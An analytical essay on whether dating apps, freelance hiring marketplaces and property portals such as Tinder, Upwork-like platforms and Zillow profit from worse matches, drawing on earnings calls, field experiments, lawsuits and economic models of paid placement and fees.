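Dating apps have made some improvements to matching. Match Group (2025) reported that a new AI ranking algorithm at Hinge had raised matches and exchanges of contact details by 15% since its launch that March. People who exchange contact details are closer to a date, and to leaving the app, than people who have only liked each other. Hinge launched the algorithm anyway, and its revenue has kept growing.

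For *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization* (2023), Rios, Saban and Zheng worked with a large American dating company that shows each user a limited number of profiles a day. Their algorithm chooses profiles based on how likely each person is to like the other. It also accounts for their finding, from the company's data, that people who have recently had matches like fewer of the profiles they see. In two field experiments, the algorithm produced at least 27% more matches than the company's own.

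The company had therefore been missing many possible matches. But it gave outside researchers its data and let them test an improvement on its users, so the missed matches look more like a result of underinvestment than of a wish to keep people single. A match in these experiments was only a mutual like. Even if 27% more matches led to 27% more relationships, the subscription app in the earlier example would lose only about 6% of its revenue per joiner. It would make up that loss if the share of users giving up each month fell from 15% to about 13.7%. An app therefore has only a weak motive to hold back an improvement of this size.

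Match Group also estimates that tests and product changes meant to improve users' experience cost Tinder about $8 million in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Without that loss, Tinder's revenue would have been level with the year before or slightly higher. In Match Group's *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), finance chief Steven Bailey puts the cost at $5 million for the first quarter and forecasts $10 million for the third and $30 million to $40 million for the whole year.

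A company that budgets for such losses is pursuing at least some improvements that cost it money. Match Group had originally set aside $60 million for them. Bailey says it lowered that estimate mainly because managers had feared that Tinder's new branding would hurt sales, and it didn't. He doesn't mention cancelling any tests.

Tinder has always encouraged quick judgements based on photographs, but in August it was still testing profiles with more text and more about the whole person. The chief executive, Spencer Rascoff, told analysts that these profiles should give people a better sense of whether they are compatible, and that they slow users down. "But we have to balance that with monetization at the same time," he added. Bailey said the redesign was the biggest reason the fourth-quarter cost could range from $7 million to $17 million.

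Rascoff's remark is unusually direct evidence that revenue can limit how much information a dating app provides about whether two people are a good fit. It doesn't show that Tinder has rejected a better profile design. Tinder would be holding down match quality if it found a design that gets people more dates and then weakened it to protect sales. Keeping that design despite the lost revenue would be evidence that it doesn't hold match quality down.

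Successful launches are also a biased sample of what companies try. The recruiting firm that Wu and Padmanabhan describe experimented with less effective technology, and the public knows about it only because an executive complained. Match Group did not describe any such experiment in its remarks to investors, but a company would be unlikely to disclose one there.

### What Tinder's ranking used to aim at

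Tinder changed the goal of its ranking in July 2026. Until then, its recommendation systems had balanced several objectives, including likes, retention and revenue, according to DatingNews (2026). Tinder combined those systems into one. Its technology chief, Vinay Kuruvila, said at a company event in September that "the only objective that our machine learning algorithms optimize on is sparks". A Spark is a conversation in which two matched users go back and forth at least six times.

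So revenue used to influence whom Tinder's users saw. The company's culture also seems to have focused on financial results. Umoh (2026), in *Tinder revolutionized dating, then stopped innovating*, reports that when Rascoff asked Tinder's employees what success looked like after he took over, many gave him the quarterly profit targets promised to investors. Even designers and engineers judged their work by financial goals.

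How much harm this did depends on how heavily revenue counted. Suppose a system scores each profile by its chance of leading to a Spark, plus a weight w times the revenue in dollars that showing it should bring in. Profile A has a 10% chance of a Spark and brings in 5 cents on average. Profile B has an 8% chance and brings in 15 cents, perhaps because people who see profiles like it tend to buy extras. B comes first if

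$$0.08 + 0.15w > 0.10 + 0.05w,$$

which means that w is greater than 0.2. With a much smaller weight, revenue only settles near ties. With a larger one, the user gets a worse match because it earns more. Nobody at the company has to intend this result. An engineer who raises w after a good sales test has capped match quality, possibly without noticing.

Ranking profiles partly by revenue could also have done users little harm. If people spend more when they see profiles they like, the most profitable profile to show will often be the best one for the user too. Outsiders know that revenue was one of Tinder's goals but not how heavily Tinder used to weight it, so they can't tell how many good matches users missed.

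Retention is an equally ambiguous goal. Kishimoto and colleagues propose ranking profiles to keep as many users as possible, which favours people with few matches over people with many. That may be fairer than maximising the total number of matches. But a user who stops logging in because she has found a partner counts as a loss, just like one who has given up.

*The Secret to Finding a Match* (Jung, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on another dating platform. It randomly divided users into four groups that allowed men and women different numbers of candidates, and people could interact only within their own group. Giving men more candidates produced the most activity, but giving women more candidates was the best way to produce matches. A company that chose between the designs by activity would therefore have picked the wrong one for its users, even if it had no wish to keep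 them single.

Bumble seems to have made fast swiping a goal, though users can swipe quickly without finding anyone. Its chief executive, Whitney Wolfe Herd, told investors in August that the company was moving away from "optimizing for swipe speed and velocity", according to Fortune.

### What happened after the switch

DatingNews gives these changes from a year earlier for Tinder.

| | Second quarter | July | August |
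|---|---|---|---|
| Sparks | −4% | −1% | +2% |
| Share of users who have a Spark | +2% | +5% | +6% |
| Daily users | −4% | −2.5% | −1% |

All three improved after the new ranking arrived in mid-July, but Tinder was changing much else too. It had just rebranded, was adding local events in more cities, and was testing a search box. Rascoff told analysts that the company had changed "every single thing about the Tinder app" within a year. He singled out better recommendations as the most important change, but the decline in daily users had been shrinking for months before the July update.

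The gains are also modest so far. If the new ranking caused the whole improvement between the second quarter and August, it raised the share of users who have a Spark by about 4%. If the old revenue goal had been suppressing good matches on a large scale, removing it should have produced a bigger jump. However, Tinder had not yet extended the system to all its users in early September, so the full effect may be larger. The new system also combined several older ones, so part of the gain may come from better engineering rather than from dropping revenue as a goal.

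Tinder could learn more from its staggered rollout. It updated recommendations for straight women first, then began extending the updates to straight men and LGBTQ+ users. But comparing straight women with straight men would be misleading, because they talk to each other, so a change for one group affects the other. A cleaner test would switch some cities to the new system and leave others on the old one.

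After the switch, third-quarter revenue was $891.2 million, only about $23 million below the $914 million that Match Group (2025) reported for the same quarter a year earlier. The company had forecast $885 million to $895 million, after allowing for a $10 million cost from Tinder's tests and changes and $15 million from a redesign of another app, Azar. If those costs came out as forecast, they would account for the whole decline, but none of these figures isolates the effect of the ranking.

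It is also too early to see whether better matches lead more users to cancel, as the subscription model predicts. A conversation in August might lead to a relationship in October and a cancelled subscription in November. To see whether better ranking costs Tinder money, an analyst would have to spend a year or more following people who joined under each system.

Tinder's revenue per monthly user rose by 6% in the second quarter, which Match Group sees as an encouraging sign. The figure rose because the number of monthly users fell by 7% while revenue fell by only 1% (0.99 / 0.93 ≈ 1.06). The people leaving had brought in little or nothing, so the increase doesn't show that users are paying more because they get better matches. Umoh concluded in October that Tinder had not yet turned its gains in matches and conversations into growth.

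### Why Tinder chose conversations

Sparks are a better measure of success than likes. Tinder set the threshold for a Spark at six exchanges after analysing millions of messages, Umoh reports, because conversations that got that far were more likely to lead to flirting and plans to meet. Rascoff said in early August that matches were up 14% on the year before, yet 1% fewer people had a Spark in July than a year earlier, so many of the additional matches evidently led to little conversation.

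Match Group also tracks whether people exchange contact details. Rascoff says these exchanges still correlate with Sparks, but they are hard to observe, and privacy rules in some countries prevent the company from inferring them.

The correlation between Sparks and dates in past conversations may weaken once a system starts trying to produce Sparks. Suppose one kind of pair has a 20% chance of a Spark, and one in ten of those conversations leads to a date. Another kind has a 12% chance of a Spark, but one in four of those conversations leads to a date. The second kind produces more dates (3% against 2%), but a system that ranks by Sparks will choose the first, favouring people who enjoy chatting over people who want to meet.

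Conversations are also a convenient goal for a subscription app because they happen before anyone leaves and give people a reason to open the app the next day. Match Group counts it as progress when users are more likely to return, including "the next month to make a new connection". A user who had found a lasting partner would not return for that. By aiming at Sparks, Tinder can serve its users better early in their search without having to decide whether it wants the search to end.

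The change still helps people who get no replies if it finds them someone who will answer. But Tinder would reveal more about its incentives if it reported how many users go on dates or leave the app after starting a relationship, and kept a ranking that raised those numbers but reduced subscriptions.

### Information that users pay to see

Tinder sells users information it already has. Its Gold subscription lets subscribers see who has liked them, according to AI Engineer's *AI Frontiers in Trust and Safety*. The cheaper Plus tier includes unlimited likes and lets people search in other locations, while the more expensive Platinum tier prioritizes a subscriber's likes.

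The list of who likes a user can save her a lot of work. Suppose 1,000 men are in her queue, 50 of them have liked her, and she likes one man in five. If she looks through the queue in random order, she will match with one man in every 100 on average, because he must be one of the 50 and she must like him too. If she looks only at the 50, she will match with one in five. The app can narrow this gap without charging her by moving the 50 towards the front of the queue, but the list would then be worth less to a subscriber.

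There are good reasons to hide likes, but they don't explain why anyone who pays can see them. Popular users may not want to face a long list of admirers, and people may be more willing to express interest if the other person finds out only when it is mutual. But the person who sent a like is no better protected when the recipient has a Gold subscription.

Hiding likes can also change who matches with whom. In the experiment by Yoo and colleagues, matched users were more alike when likes were hidden. More similar partners may suit each other just as well, so this difference doesn't mean that hiding likes makes matches worse.

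Paid priority works differently, because places at the front are limited. If a woman looks at 30 of the 100 people who have liked her, a subscriber who moves into the first 30 pushes someone else out. If all 100 pay for priority, none of them gains anything. The order she sees people in also depends partly on who paid rather than on who suits her. Kuruvila's statement about Sparks covers Tinder's machine-learning algorithms, but as long as Tinder sells priority, money still influences some introductions. In defense of paid priority, paying is sometimes a sign of serious interest.

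Hinge charges users to filter people by effort. Its Signals badge marks people who take part thoughtfully, for instance by sending a comment with a like, and subscribers can filter for it. Match Group says the feature has led to more conversations. Users without a subscription can still meet people with the badge but have to find them among everyone else.

These products make the search slower for people who don't pay. They don't cap match quality in the strict sense, because free users don't get worse partners than the app could find for them. The slower free search is close to Wittbrodt's slowed-down cheap pool. It also means that Tinder risks losing paid sales whenever it improves the free version, even if nobody leaves the app any sooner.

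### What the new AI features are for

The large apps are adding AI to most stages of the search.

| App | Feature | What it does | Mostly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinder | Chemistry | Uses questionnaires and, optionally, the photos on a user's phone to personalise recommendations | Speed, possibly fit information |
| Tinder | AI profile building | Helps users make a fuller profile | Speed |
| Tinder | Search | Finds people who match a written description | Speed |
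| Hinge | Your Type Lately | Adjusts recommendations to what a user says she wants | Speed, possibly fit information |
| Hinge | Convo Starters | Suggests opening messages | Speed |
| Grindr | Edge | Evaluates compatibility and recommends dates | Speed, possibly fit information |

Most of these features help people find or talk to someone sooner. It is unknown whether Chemistry or Edge can also predict which couples will last, and research on predicting attraction gives little reason to assume they can. The apps' focus on speed is consistent with the incentive in the model by Antler and colleagues, but it is equally consistent with speed being easier to improve than match quality.

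Hinge is also building a system that decides when a user needs help and whether to offer a tip, a nudge or something else. It uses reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error from a reward that Hinge chooses. The system may learn to get people off the app if it is rewarded for dates, or to keep them there if it is rewarded for return visits. Match Group describes Hinge's goal as getting users out on great dates, but doesn't specify the reward.

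Marketplace reports that Grindr, an app for gay men and other LGBTQ+ people, charges $120 a month for its Edge upgrade, while most upgrades on dating apps cost between $15 and $50. Fewer than one in ten Grindr users subscribe, but subscribers bring in more than 80% of its revenue. In Gieselmann's model, a platform that could otherwise profit from delay should charge a high price like this. If Edge finds someone a partner in one month instead of four, Grindr collects $120, as much as it would from four months at $30.

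The same price gives Grindr a reason not to make its free recommendations so good that fewer people need Edge. Free users may still benefit, because Edge has to match subscribers with other people, and most people on the app don't pay. The effect on free users will depend on whether Grindr improves matching for both people in a pair or only finds subscribers the people they want.

About 10% of the Canadian users who had access to Tinder's new search box tried it in the first weeks. Rascoff told analysts in August that the company could consider charging for its new search and events features, but had only begun to discuss it. A tool that helps users find people more efficiently could thus end up behind the same paywall as the list of likes.

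### What the lawsuits establish

In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, sued Match Group, alleging that its site Match.com told non-subscribers that someone was interested in them even when the company had already flagged the sender's account as probably fraudulent. They had to subscribe to see who it was. The FTC counted 499,691 subscriptions bought within 24 hours of receiving such a notification between June 2016 and May 2018. It also alleged that Match.com shielded existing subscribers from messages sent by the same suspicious accounts.

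Match Group called the allegations meritless. In 2022 a federal judge dismissed the claims about the messages because American law protects websites from liability for content their users create. So no court decided whether the messages had deceived anyone. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $14 million to settle the remaining claims, which concerned billing disputes, difficult cancellation and a guarantee of six free months for subscribers who did not "meet someone special" in their first six. The FTC said Match.com had not made the guarantee's conditions clear.

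The allegation about messages concerns deception rather than bad matching, but it shows a weakness of selling hidden likes, which is that users can't judge them until they have paid. At the moment of sale, a like from a swindler, or from someone the user would never consider, is worth as much to the company as one from a perfect partner.

The six users who filed *Oksayan v. Match Group* in California in 2024 came closer to accusing apps of keeping people searching. They alleged that Tinder, Hinge and The League use game-like features to draw users into a "perpetual pay-to-play loop". Match Group called the suit ridiculous and said that its business model does not depend on advertising or engagement metrics, and that it tries to get people on dates and off its apps.

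The company's accounts support its point about advertising. Its point about engagement is harder to accept because Tinder's former ranking was designed partly for retention and revenue. That doesn't prove the plaintiffs' case, because an app can encourage compulsive use and also show people the best candidates it has. The suit produced no court finding on how the apps choose whom to introduce.

In a third case, *Candelore v. Tinder*, a user challenged Tinder's former practice of charging people aged 30 and over more for the same subscription. Match Group settled in 2025 after a decade of litigation. The case concerned prices rather than bad matches, but it is relevant to Gieselmann's model, in which tailored fees remove the motive for delay. Age is one of the easiest ways for a dating app to tailor its fees, but using it can bring legal trouble.

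### Selling relief and withholding partners

The apps' price lists show that they sell relief from frictions they could remove for everyone. There is also reasonably good evidence that revenue once influenced whom Tinder showed its users. The stronger accusation, that an app identifies a suitable partner and deliberately shows the user someone worse, remains unproved. The improvements that Hinge and Tinder have launched are evidence against this being a general practice, but they don't rule out that it sometimes happens.

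Tinder may have records that would show whether it held down match quality in the past. A system that balanced likes, retention and revenue had to estimate each of them for the profiles it ranked. If Tinder kept those estimates, an auditor could rerank the old queues with the weight on revenue set to zero. The number of profiles that changed position, and the likes users could have expected from the new order, would give a first measure of how much the revenue goal had lowered match quality.

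## Hiring platforms: measuring what paid placement does to matches

Tinder can count conversations but rarely learns whether they led to a relationship. A freelance marketplace, which connects employers with remote workers for short jobs, usually knows who hired whom because the employer pays the worker through it. Several marketplaces have let economists test what happens to hiring when workers pay to be noticed.

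### Who pays, and for what

Job boards such as Indeed earn most of their money from employers who pay to promote vacancies. LinkedIn sells job advertisements and recruiting tools to employers and subscriptions to jobseekers. Freelance marketplaces such as Upwork usually take a share of workers' earnings and sell extras. *How Do Intermediaries Shape Labor Market Efficiency?* (Haanwinckel, Sahni and Waisman, 2025) lists the fees of 20 online labour platforms, recorded in May 2025.

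| Type of fee | Platforms charging it, out of 20 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A fee on matches | 17 | Upwork, Fiverr, TaskRabbit |
| A premium option for workers | 10 | Upwork, Freelancer, Care.com |
| A premium option for employers | 10 | Upwork, 99designs, Care.com |
| A fee to take part at all | 2 | Care.com, Outsourcely |

Eleven of the 20 platforms combined match fees with a premium option, and six relied on match fees alone. One of those six, Thumbtack, actually charges workers for leads, so they pay when an employer contacts them rather than when they get the job.

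A success fee works only if the platform can confirm the hire and collect the fee. Freelance marketplaces can do both because they process payments, settle disputes and offer tools for monitoring remote work, services that give both sides a reason to stay on the platform. Job boards often can't track applicants after they apply, so charging for clicks or applications is easier.

Haanwinckel and colleagues suggest two reasons so few platforms charge people to join. A fraudulent platform could collect joining fees without finding anyone work, so honest platforms avoid such fees to show they are genuine. Asking for payment details also drives away newcomers who only want to try the service.

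Some marketplaces have added charges at earlier stages of hiring. *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) studies one where workers spend "coins", which cost $0.15 each, to apply for jobs. In 2021 the marketplace also began letting workers bid coins for a place at the top of an employer's list of applicants.

Application charges can bring in a lot of money. The average job posting there attracted 20 applications, and employers spent an average of $257 per posting. If every application cost ten coins, or $1.50 (an illustrative figure), the marketplace would collect $30 per posting, compared with about $38.50 from a 15% success fee. But the marketplace collects application charges even if nobody is hired, and this revenue grows with the number of applicants even when the number of hires doesn't.

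### An experiment with 465,000 employers

The marketplace that worked with Haanwinckel and colleagues already took 15% of workers' earnings and sold them premium memberships when it introduced advertisements in 2019. From 29 April to 31 July, it randomly divided 464,986 employers into two nearly equal groups. One group saw the usual lists of workers, which the marketplace ranked mainly by the chance of a successful match.

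For the other group, the marketplace added an advertisement for a premium member at the top of each page of results. It advertised the highest-ranked premium member from the usual results on the first page, the second-highest on the second page, and so on. Advertisements made up only 6.7% of the search results these employers saw. The table shows what employers did in the 60 days after they entered the experiment.

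| Share of employers who | With the usual lists | Change with advertisements (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a premium worker | 24.8% | +1.55 |
| Clicked on a basic worker | 29.9% | −1.21 |
| Invited a premium worker to apply | 19.3% | +0.57 |
| Invited a basic worker to apply | 23.7% | −0.54 |
| Hired a premium worker | 11.7% | 0.00 |
| Hired a basic worker | 14.3% | −0.25 |
| Hired anyone | 29.3% | −0.26 |

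The advertisements made employers look at premium workers more often, but employers didn't hire them any more often. They hired fewer basic workers, so the share of employers who hired anyone fell by 0.263 percentage points, or 0.9%.

Employers clicked on premium workers and invited them more often, so they don't seem to have taken an advertisement as a sign of desperation. The economists found the same pattern when they compared how employers in the two groups treated the same workers on the first page of results, so it didn't arise just because the groups saw different people. The most likely explanation is that employers have limited attention and gave some of it to workers who suited them less well.

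The estimate of the fall in total hiring is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.52 percentage points. The evidence that basic workers lost jobs is firmer. *Freelancers Advertising RCT* (2026) shows that the economists registered the trial only in August 2026, so there is no public plan from before the experiment to compare the results with.

Haanwinckel and colleagues calculate that the advertisements cost the marketplace more than $4 million in match fees, which looks too high. A fall of 0.263 percentage points among 233,211 employers means that about 613 fewer of them hired someone. For the loss to reach $4 million, each would have had to pay a worker about $43,000, yet their calculation assumes that a job lasts one month.

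The marketplace could make up a loss of 0.9% of its match fees fairly easily. Match fees bring in about 90% of its revenue and premium memberships about 10%. If it showed the advertisements to every employer, membership income would have to rise by about 8% to offset the loss. Workers might well pay that much more for a membership that puts them at the top of the page.

The marketplace favoured workers who paid, even though it collected success fees, because it could also sell priority. In INSEAD Knowledge, Wu and Padmanabhan recommend commissions to align matchmakers' interests with their customers'. The experiment suggests that a commission isn't enough to do this if the platform can also charge for visibility.

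Wu and Padmanabhan describe a recruiting firm that weakened its matching technology, but they call their evidence anecdotal. The marketplace experiment measured actual hires on a platform that kept its ranking system and let payment override part of the result.

### How a 0.9% fall becomes a 4.2% gain

The experiment tested a small increase in favouritism on one platform. To estimate what would happen if no platform could sell premium memberships, Haanwinckel and colleagues built a model with ten competing platforms. Workers in the model join for free, without knowing whether a platform suits them, and learn that it does when they get their first job there. Experienced workers have more to lose by leaving, so they are willing to pay for a membership.

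When the platform gets an opportunity to fill a vacancy, it looks for the worker closest to what the employer needs. In a share γ of cases, it considers only premium members. The chance of filling the vacancy is

$$\gamma\left[1-e^{-n_p/D}\right]+(1-\gamma)\,\varphi\left[1-e^{-(n_b+n_p)/D}\right],$$

where n_p and n_b are the numbers of premium and basic accounts, φ is the share of all these accounts that belong to suitable workers, and 1/D is the chance that a given worker is close enough to a given job. The economists set D at 13,500.

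The one advantage of premium-only searches is that every premium member is a real person who can find work on the platform. Many basic accounts belong to people who have left, and an ordinary search can waste an employer's time by picking one of these accounts.

By the economists' estimates, an ordinary search is still more than twice as likely to fill a vacancy as a premium-only search. Out of every 1,000 accounts, about 95 are premium. Of the other 905, roughly 145 belong to suitable workers, 63 to unsuitable ones and 697 to people who have left. An ordinary search can therefore end in a match with any of 240 people, compared with 95 for a premium-only search.

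In the model, platforms normally restrict 4.6% of searches to premium members, and the experiment raised that share by about 1.8 percentage points. If that increase lowers hiring by 0.9%, removing the restriction entirely should raise hiring by roughly 2.3%. The increase is 3.4% in the full model, where workers, employers and platforms also respond to the change.

Welfare here means the value of the work done minus all search costs, including the cost of running the platforms. In the model, search costs use up 58.6% of output, leaving 41.4%. A ban raises output by 3.4% and the share left after search costs to about 41.7%, so welfare rises by 4.2%. Platforms replace some of the lost membership income by raising success fees from 15% to 16.3% of earnings.

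The 4.2% estimate is much less certain than it looks. If the measured fall in total hiring had been a tenth smaller and the fall in hiring of basic workers had been the same, the estimated gain would have been 3.8%. The confidence interval for total hiring allows for errors much bigger than a tenth. The economists also knew the membership status of only some workers and had to assume that the rest were half as likely to be premium members.

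The model is also built for freelance markets, where a worker takes many short jobs and employers have trouble finding the right person. When jobs are valuable enough relative to the cost of search, platforms in the model stop selling memberships because they earn more from match fees. The 4.2% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to permanent jobs on LinkedIn or Indeed, where people change jobs less often and the platform usually doesn't collect a share of the salary.

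### Why competition can increase steering

Haanwinckel and colleagues also used the model to study stronger competition between platforms. They cut the average cost of joining a platform by about a tenth, which made platforms closer substitutes.

| Effect of stronger competition | Memberships banned | Memberships allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Success fee | −1.7% | −3.9% |
| Membership fee | none charged | +24% |
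| Welfare | +0.4% | −0.6% |

Competition lowers success fees, and users gain if platforms can't sell memberships. If platforms can sell them, success fees fall even further, but the platform then earns less from each successful match and so loses less by forgoing a match. It therefore gives premium members more priority and charges them more for it. The harm from the extra favouritism outweighs the benefit of easier joining.

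Newcomers in the model can't tell how quickly a particular platform finds people work, so they expect the average. A platform therefore can't attract newcomers by treating basic workers better. Competition might help more if platforms had to publish how many new workers found a job within two months.

The result also makes markets harder to compare. Success fees fell more where platforms sell memberships, so someone who looked only at those fees would conclude that competition had helped most there.

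### When paying to be noticed helps

In the experiment that Filippas and colleagues describe, workers could bid for one of three places at the top of a job's list of applications. The experiment ran in September and October 2021 and included 106,788 employers. Some employers saw the boosted applications at the top, while others saw the usual order. The workers didn't know which group an employer was in.

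Applicants tended to pay when they were good candidates. Among employers who saw the usual order, about 3% of the applications that workers had tried to boost led to a hire, compared with 1.5% of the others. Boosting an application to the top raised the chance of getting the job by a further 41%. About four-fifths of that effect came from the position and the rest from a "Highly Interested" label.

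Employers didn't hire detectably more or fewer people overall, so boosted applicants mostly took jobs from other applicants. Employers were also about as satisfied with their hires. The hiring result is compatible with the 0.9% fall in the other experiment, which would have been far too small to detect here. Boosting and labelling applications could have lowered the number of hires per posting by as much as 9% or raised it by as much as 5%.

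Boosting an application is better evidence that a worker suits a job than buying a premium membership. Workers who boost an application choose a particular job, often because they know they suit it, whereas a premium membership applies to every search in which the worker appears, whether or not she suits the employer who sees her advertisement.

A third experiment shows that a paid product can increase the total number of matches. *Costly Capacity Signaling Increases Matching Efficiency* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) studies an "available now" badge that workers could rent for 30 cents a week. The badge didn't change anyone's position in the search results. A random half of 84,425 employers could see it, and those employers signed about 2.6% more contracts than the others.

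For years, workers had been able to state their availability for free. About 89% said they could work more than 30 hours a week, but they accepted only 38% of invitations. Charging a small weekly fee for an availability badge discouraged people who didn't want more work. Employers who could see the badge also sent more invitations in total, so workers without one didn't lose out overall.

The marketplace then introduced the badge for everyone. Two years later, workers still received about 50% more invitations when they rented it. The platform earned money from the badge by giving employers information they didn't have, without moving any workers down the list.

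### Why some limits help

Oneflare, a marketplace for tradespeople and other service providers, lets at most three providers contact a customer who posts a job. *Strategic Limitation of Market Accessibility* (Teh, Wang and Watanabe, 2023) shows how such a limit can produce more matches even when showing more options costs the platform nothing.

The model has two sellers and several buyers, but it can also describe two identical jobs and three workers. Each worker can apply for only one job, and the workers can't coordinate. The platform randomly chooses which workers see each job, independently for the two jobs.

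| Workers who see each job | Chance that one job stays empty | Average number of jobs filled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1 in 6 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 1.75 |

Suppose there are three workers and two jobs. If only one worker sees each job, the same person may see both, and she can take only one. If all three workers see both jobs, they may all apply for the same one. If two workers see each job, a job stays empty only if the same two people see both jobs and choose the same one.

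Teh and colleagues prove that a platform charging a fee per transaction shows each job to the number of workers that produces the most value, because the platform can collect all the gains. Workers in this example would prefer as few people as possible to see each job, because they would face fewer rivals and employers would have to offer better terms. Employers want at least as many applicants as is best overall, and often more.

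A field experiment supports the idea that some jobs attract too many applicants. Horton, Vasserman and Watt (2024), in *Reducing congestion in labor markets*, report that an online labour market put a soft cap on applications for some vacancies, and employers could remove the cap with one click. The number of applicants fell by 11%, with no discernible effect on whether employers hired anyone or on how well the match worked out.

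If employers make as many hires from 11% fewer applications, each application is about 12% more likely to succeed. *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications*, an earlier presentation of the work by Horton and Vasserman, put the improvement at 17%. It also concluded that, for many employers, more applications weren't worth the effort of clicking the button.

A platform's fees determine whether it would want such a cap. If the marketplace in the earlier example collected $30 in application charges per posting, 11% fewer applications would cost it $3.30 per posting. If it charged only a success fee, it would lose nothing because the number of hires didn't change. A board that charges employers per application would also lose revenue unless employers paid more for each one. Similarly, a board paid by the click needs higher bids when its matching improves.

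More applications can raise workers' earnings and still be wasteful. *Subsidizing Job Search Considered Harmful* (Filippas, Fradkin and Horton, 2023) reports preliminary results from an experiment that subsidised newcomers' job search. At the best subsidy level, each dollar led to $16 in additional earnings, after accounting for jobs that other workers lost. But newcomers spent so much time and effort searching that the subsidy lowered welfare overall.

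*Managing Congestion in Matching Markets* explains how this waste arises. Each applicant has a reason to send more applications, but employers can't read them all. Limiting applications or raising the cost of applying can leave one or both sides better off. The problem is worst when employers are scarce.

Not every market has too many applications. *Why Don't Jobseekers Search More?* (Vyborny, Garlick and colleagues, 2024) studied a job platform in Pakistan where making applications easier to start increased their number by 600%. The additional applications were about as productive as the earlier ones, so a cap there would probably have deprived jobseekers of opportunities.

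A platform can also spread applicants out without capping applications. In *Competition Avoidance vs. Herding in Job Search*, Fradkin, Bhole and Horton (2026) found that when a job board showed how many people had already applied for a vacancy, jobseekers sent more applications and directed them towards vacancies with few applicants. For a board that earns money from applications, this is a better fit than a cap because it doesn't reduce their number.

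### What AI has done for hiring

Algorithms were increasing hires before the current generation of AI. *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* describes an experiment in which an online labour market recommended workers to employers with technical vacancies. These employers filled 20% more of their vacancies than similar employers who received no recommendations, with no evidence that they hired fewer candidates who had not been recommended. The recommendations helped most with jobs that would otherwise have attracted few applicants.

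Algorithmic help with résumés has also led to hires. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers. Those who received the help were 8% more likely to find work, and employers showed no sign of being less satisfied with them. But some of these jobs may have come at the expense of applicants without help, so total hires may have risen by less than 8%.

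The benefit may be smaller now that everyone can get such help. Filippas and colleagues note that generative AI lets people write cover letters and adapt their résumés with almost no effort, including for jobs that don't suit them. A tailored application used to suggest real interest because it took effort. If it no longer suggests that, employers may value signals that applicants still have to pay for, such as boosted applications, and platforms can charge more for them.

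*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent experiment, which tested a recommendation system designed to fill jobs. The team worked with Timee, Japan's largest platform for one-off shifts. Workers save the types of job they like as favourites and get a notification when an employer posts a matching shift. The first suitable applicant gets the shift.

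Timee's existing system recommended the jobs each worker was most likely to save. Many of these were popular but rarely available. The new system gives priority to jobs that employers have posted recently and had trouble filling. In a simulation, it showed active jobs to about 36 workers per round and inactive ones to about 3, whereas the existing system showed each kind to about 19. The share of jobseekers who found work rose from 57.6% to 70%.

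Timee then used the new system for a month in early 2026 in Aomori, a rural prefecture, and kept the old one in neighbouring Iwate. Compared with Iwate, Aomori gained about nine matches a day. Timee keeps the total number of matches confidential, but just under 10,000 shifts were posted in about six weeks and roughly 85% of them were filled, so nine a day would be an increase of around 4%.

The recommendations may not have caused this increase. The share of available places that workers filled didn't change, so the extra matches probably came from employers in Aomori posting more shifts. Better recommendations might have encouraged them to post more, but the rise could also have been chance. The experiment had only one prefecture in each group and ten days of data from before the change, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The fill rate was already high, so there was much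 less room for improvement than in the simulation.

The experiment provides better evidence about how workers responded. They were slightly more likely to save a job they saw under the new system, even though the old system was designed to show them jobs they would save. The new system repeated jobs less often, and people rarely save a job they have already passed over several times. The total number of saved jobs didn't change detectably, so a platform that judged its recommendations by that number would have seen no reason to switch.

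## Housing platforms: following the money from listings to agents

Property portals resemble job boards more than dating apps, because people usually search for free and the other side pays. Zillow, the most visited American portal, earns money directly from a homebuyer only if she takes out one of its mortgages, according to Zillow (2026). Most of its income comes from agents and landlords. The table's figures come from *Zillow Group Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Sanders, 2026).

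| Zillow, third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Change from a year earlier | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | $419 million | −4% | Mostly agents, for enquiries, featured listings and software |
| Rentals | $220 million | +26% | Mostly property managers, for advertising |
| Mortgages | $70 million | +32% | Borrowers, and lenders who advertise |
| Total, including other income | $724 million | +7% | |

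Other housing platforms charge differently. British estate agents usually pay Rightmove or Zoopla a monthly subscription to advertise homes, and Airbnb takes a percentage of each booking. A seller's agent can also pay to make one home more prominent. Agents used Showcase, Zillow's version, for 3.4% of new listings in the last quarter of 2025, according to Inman (2026).

When a buyer clicks "Contact Agent" on a home, Zillow passes her enquiry to a buyer's agent who works with Zillow, not to the agent selling the home. In Zillow's older system, agents buy advertising in a zip code and receive enquiries in proportion to what they spend. In the newer one, Zillow Preferred, selected agents pay for an enquiry only when a sale closes, by giving Zillow a share of their commission. Real Estate News' *Could referral fees be real estate’s next legal flashpoint?* (2026) puts that share at 30% to 40%.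 About two-thirds of buyers' enquiries went to Preferred agents in the third quarter of 2026, up from a third a year earlier, and Zillow plans to reach 100% in the first half of 2027.

### What an enquiry is worth to an agent

If q is the chance that an enquiry leads to a sale, C the agent's commission and t the cost of the time she spends on each enquiry, the most she would pay for one is

$$V = qC - t.$$

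Suppose a buyer's agent earns 2.5% on a $400,000 home, or $10,000. One enquiry in 20 leads to a sale, and each enquiry takes $100 of her time, so an enquiry is worth $400 to her on average. The portal then uses AI to screen out half of the enquiries, none of which would have led to a sale. Each remaining enquiry now has a one in 10 chance of leading to a sale and is worth $900.

| | 1,000 enquiries | 500 better enquiries |
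|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50 | 50 |
| Agents' commissions | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost of agents' time | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Most that agents would pay | $400,000 | $450,000 |
| Portal's revenue at $175 an enquiry | $175,000 | $87,500 |
| Portal's revenue at 35% of commissions | $175,000 | $175,000 |

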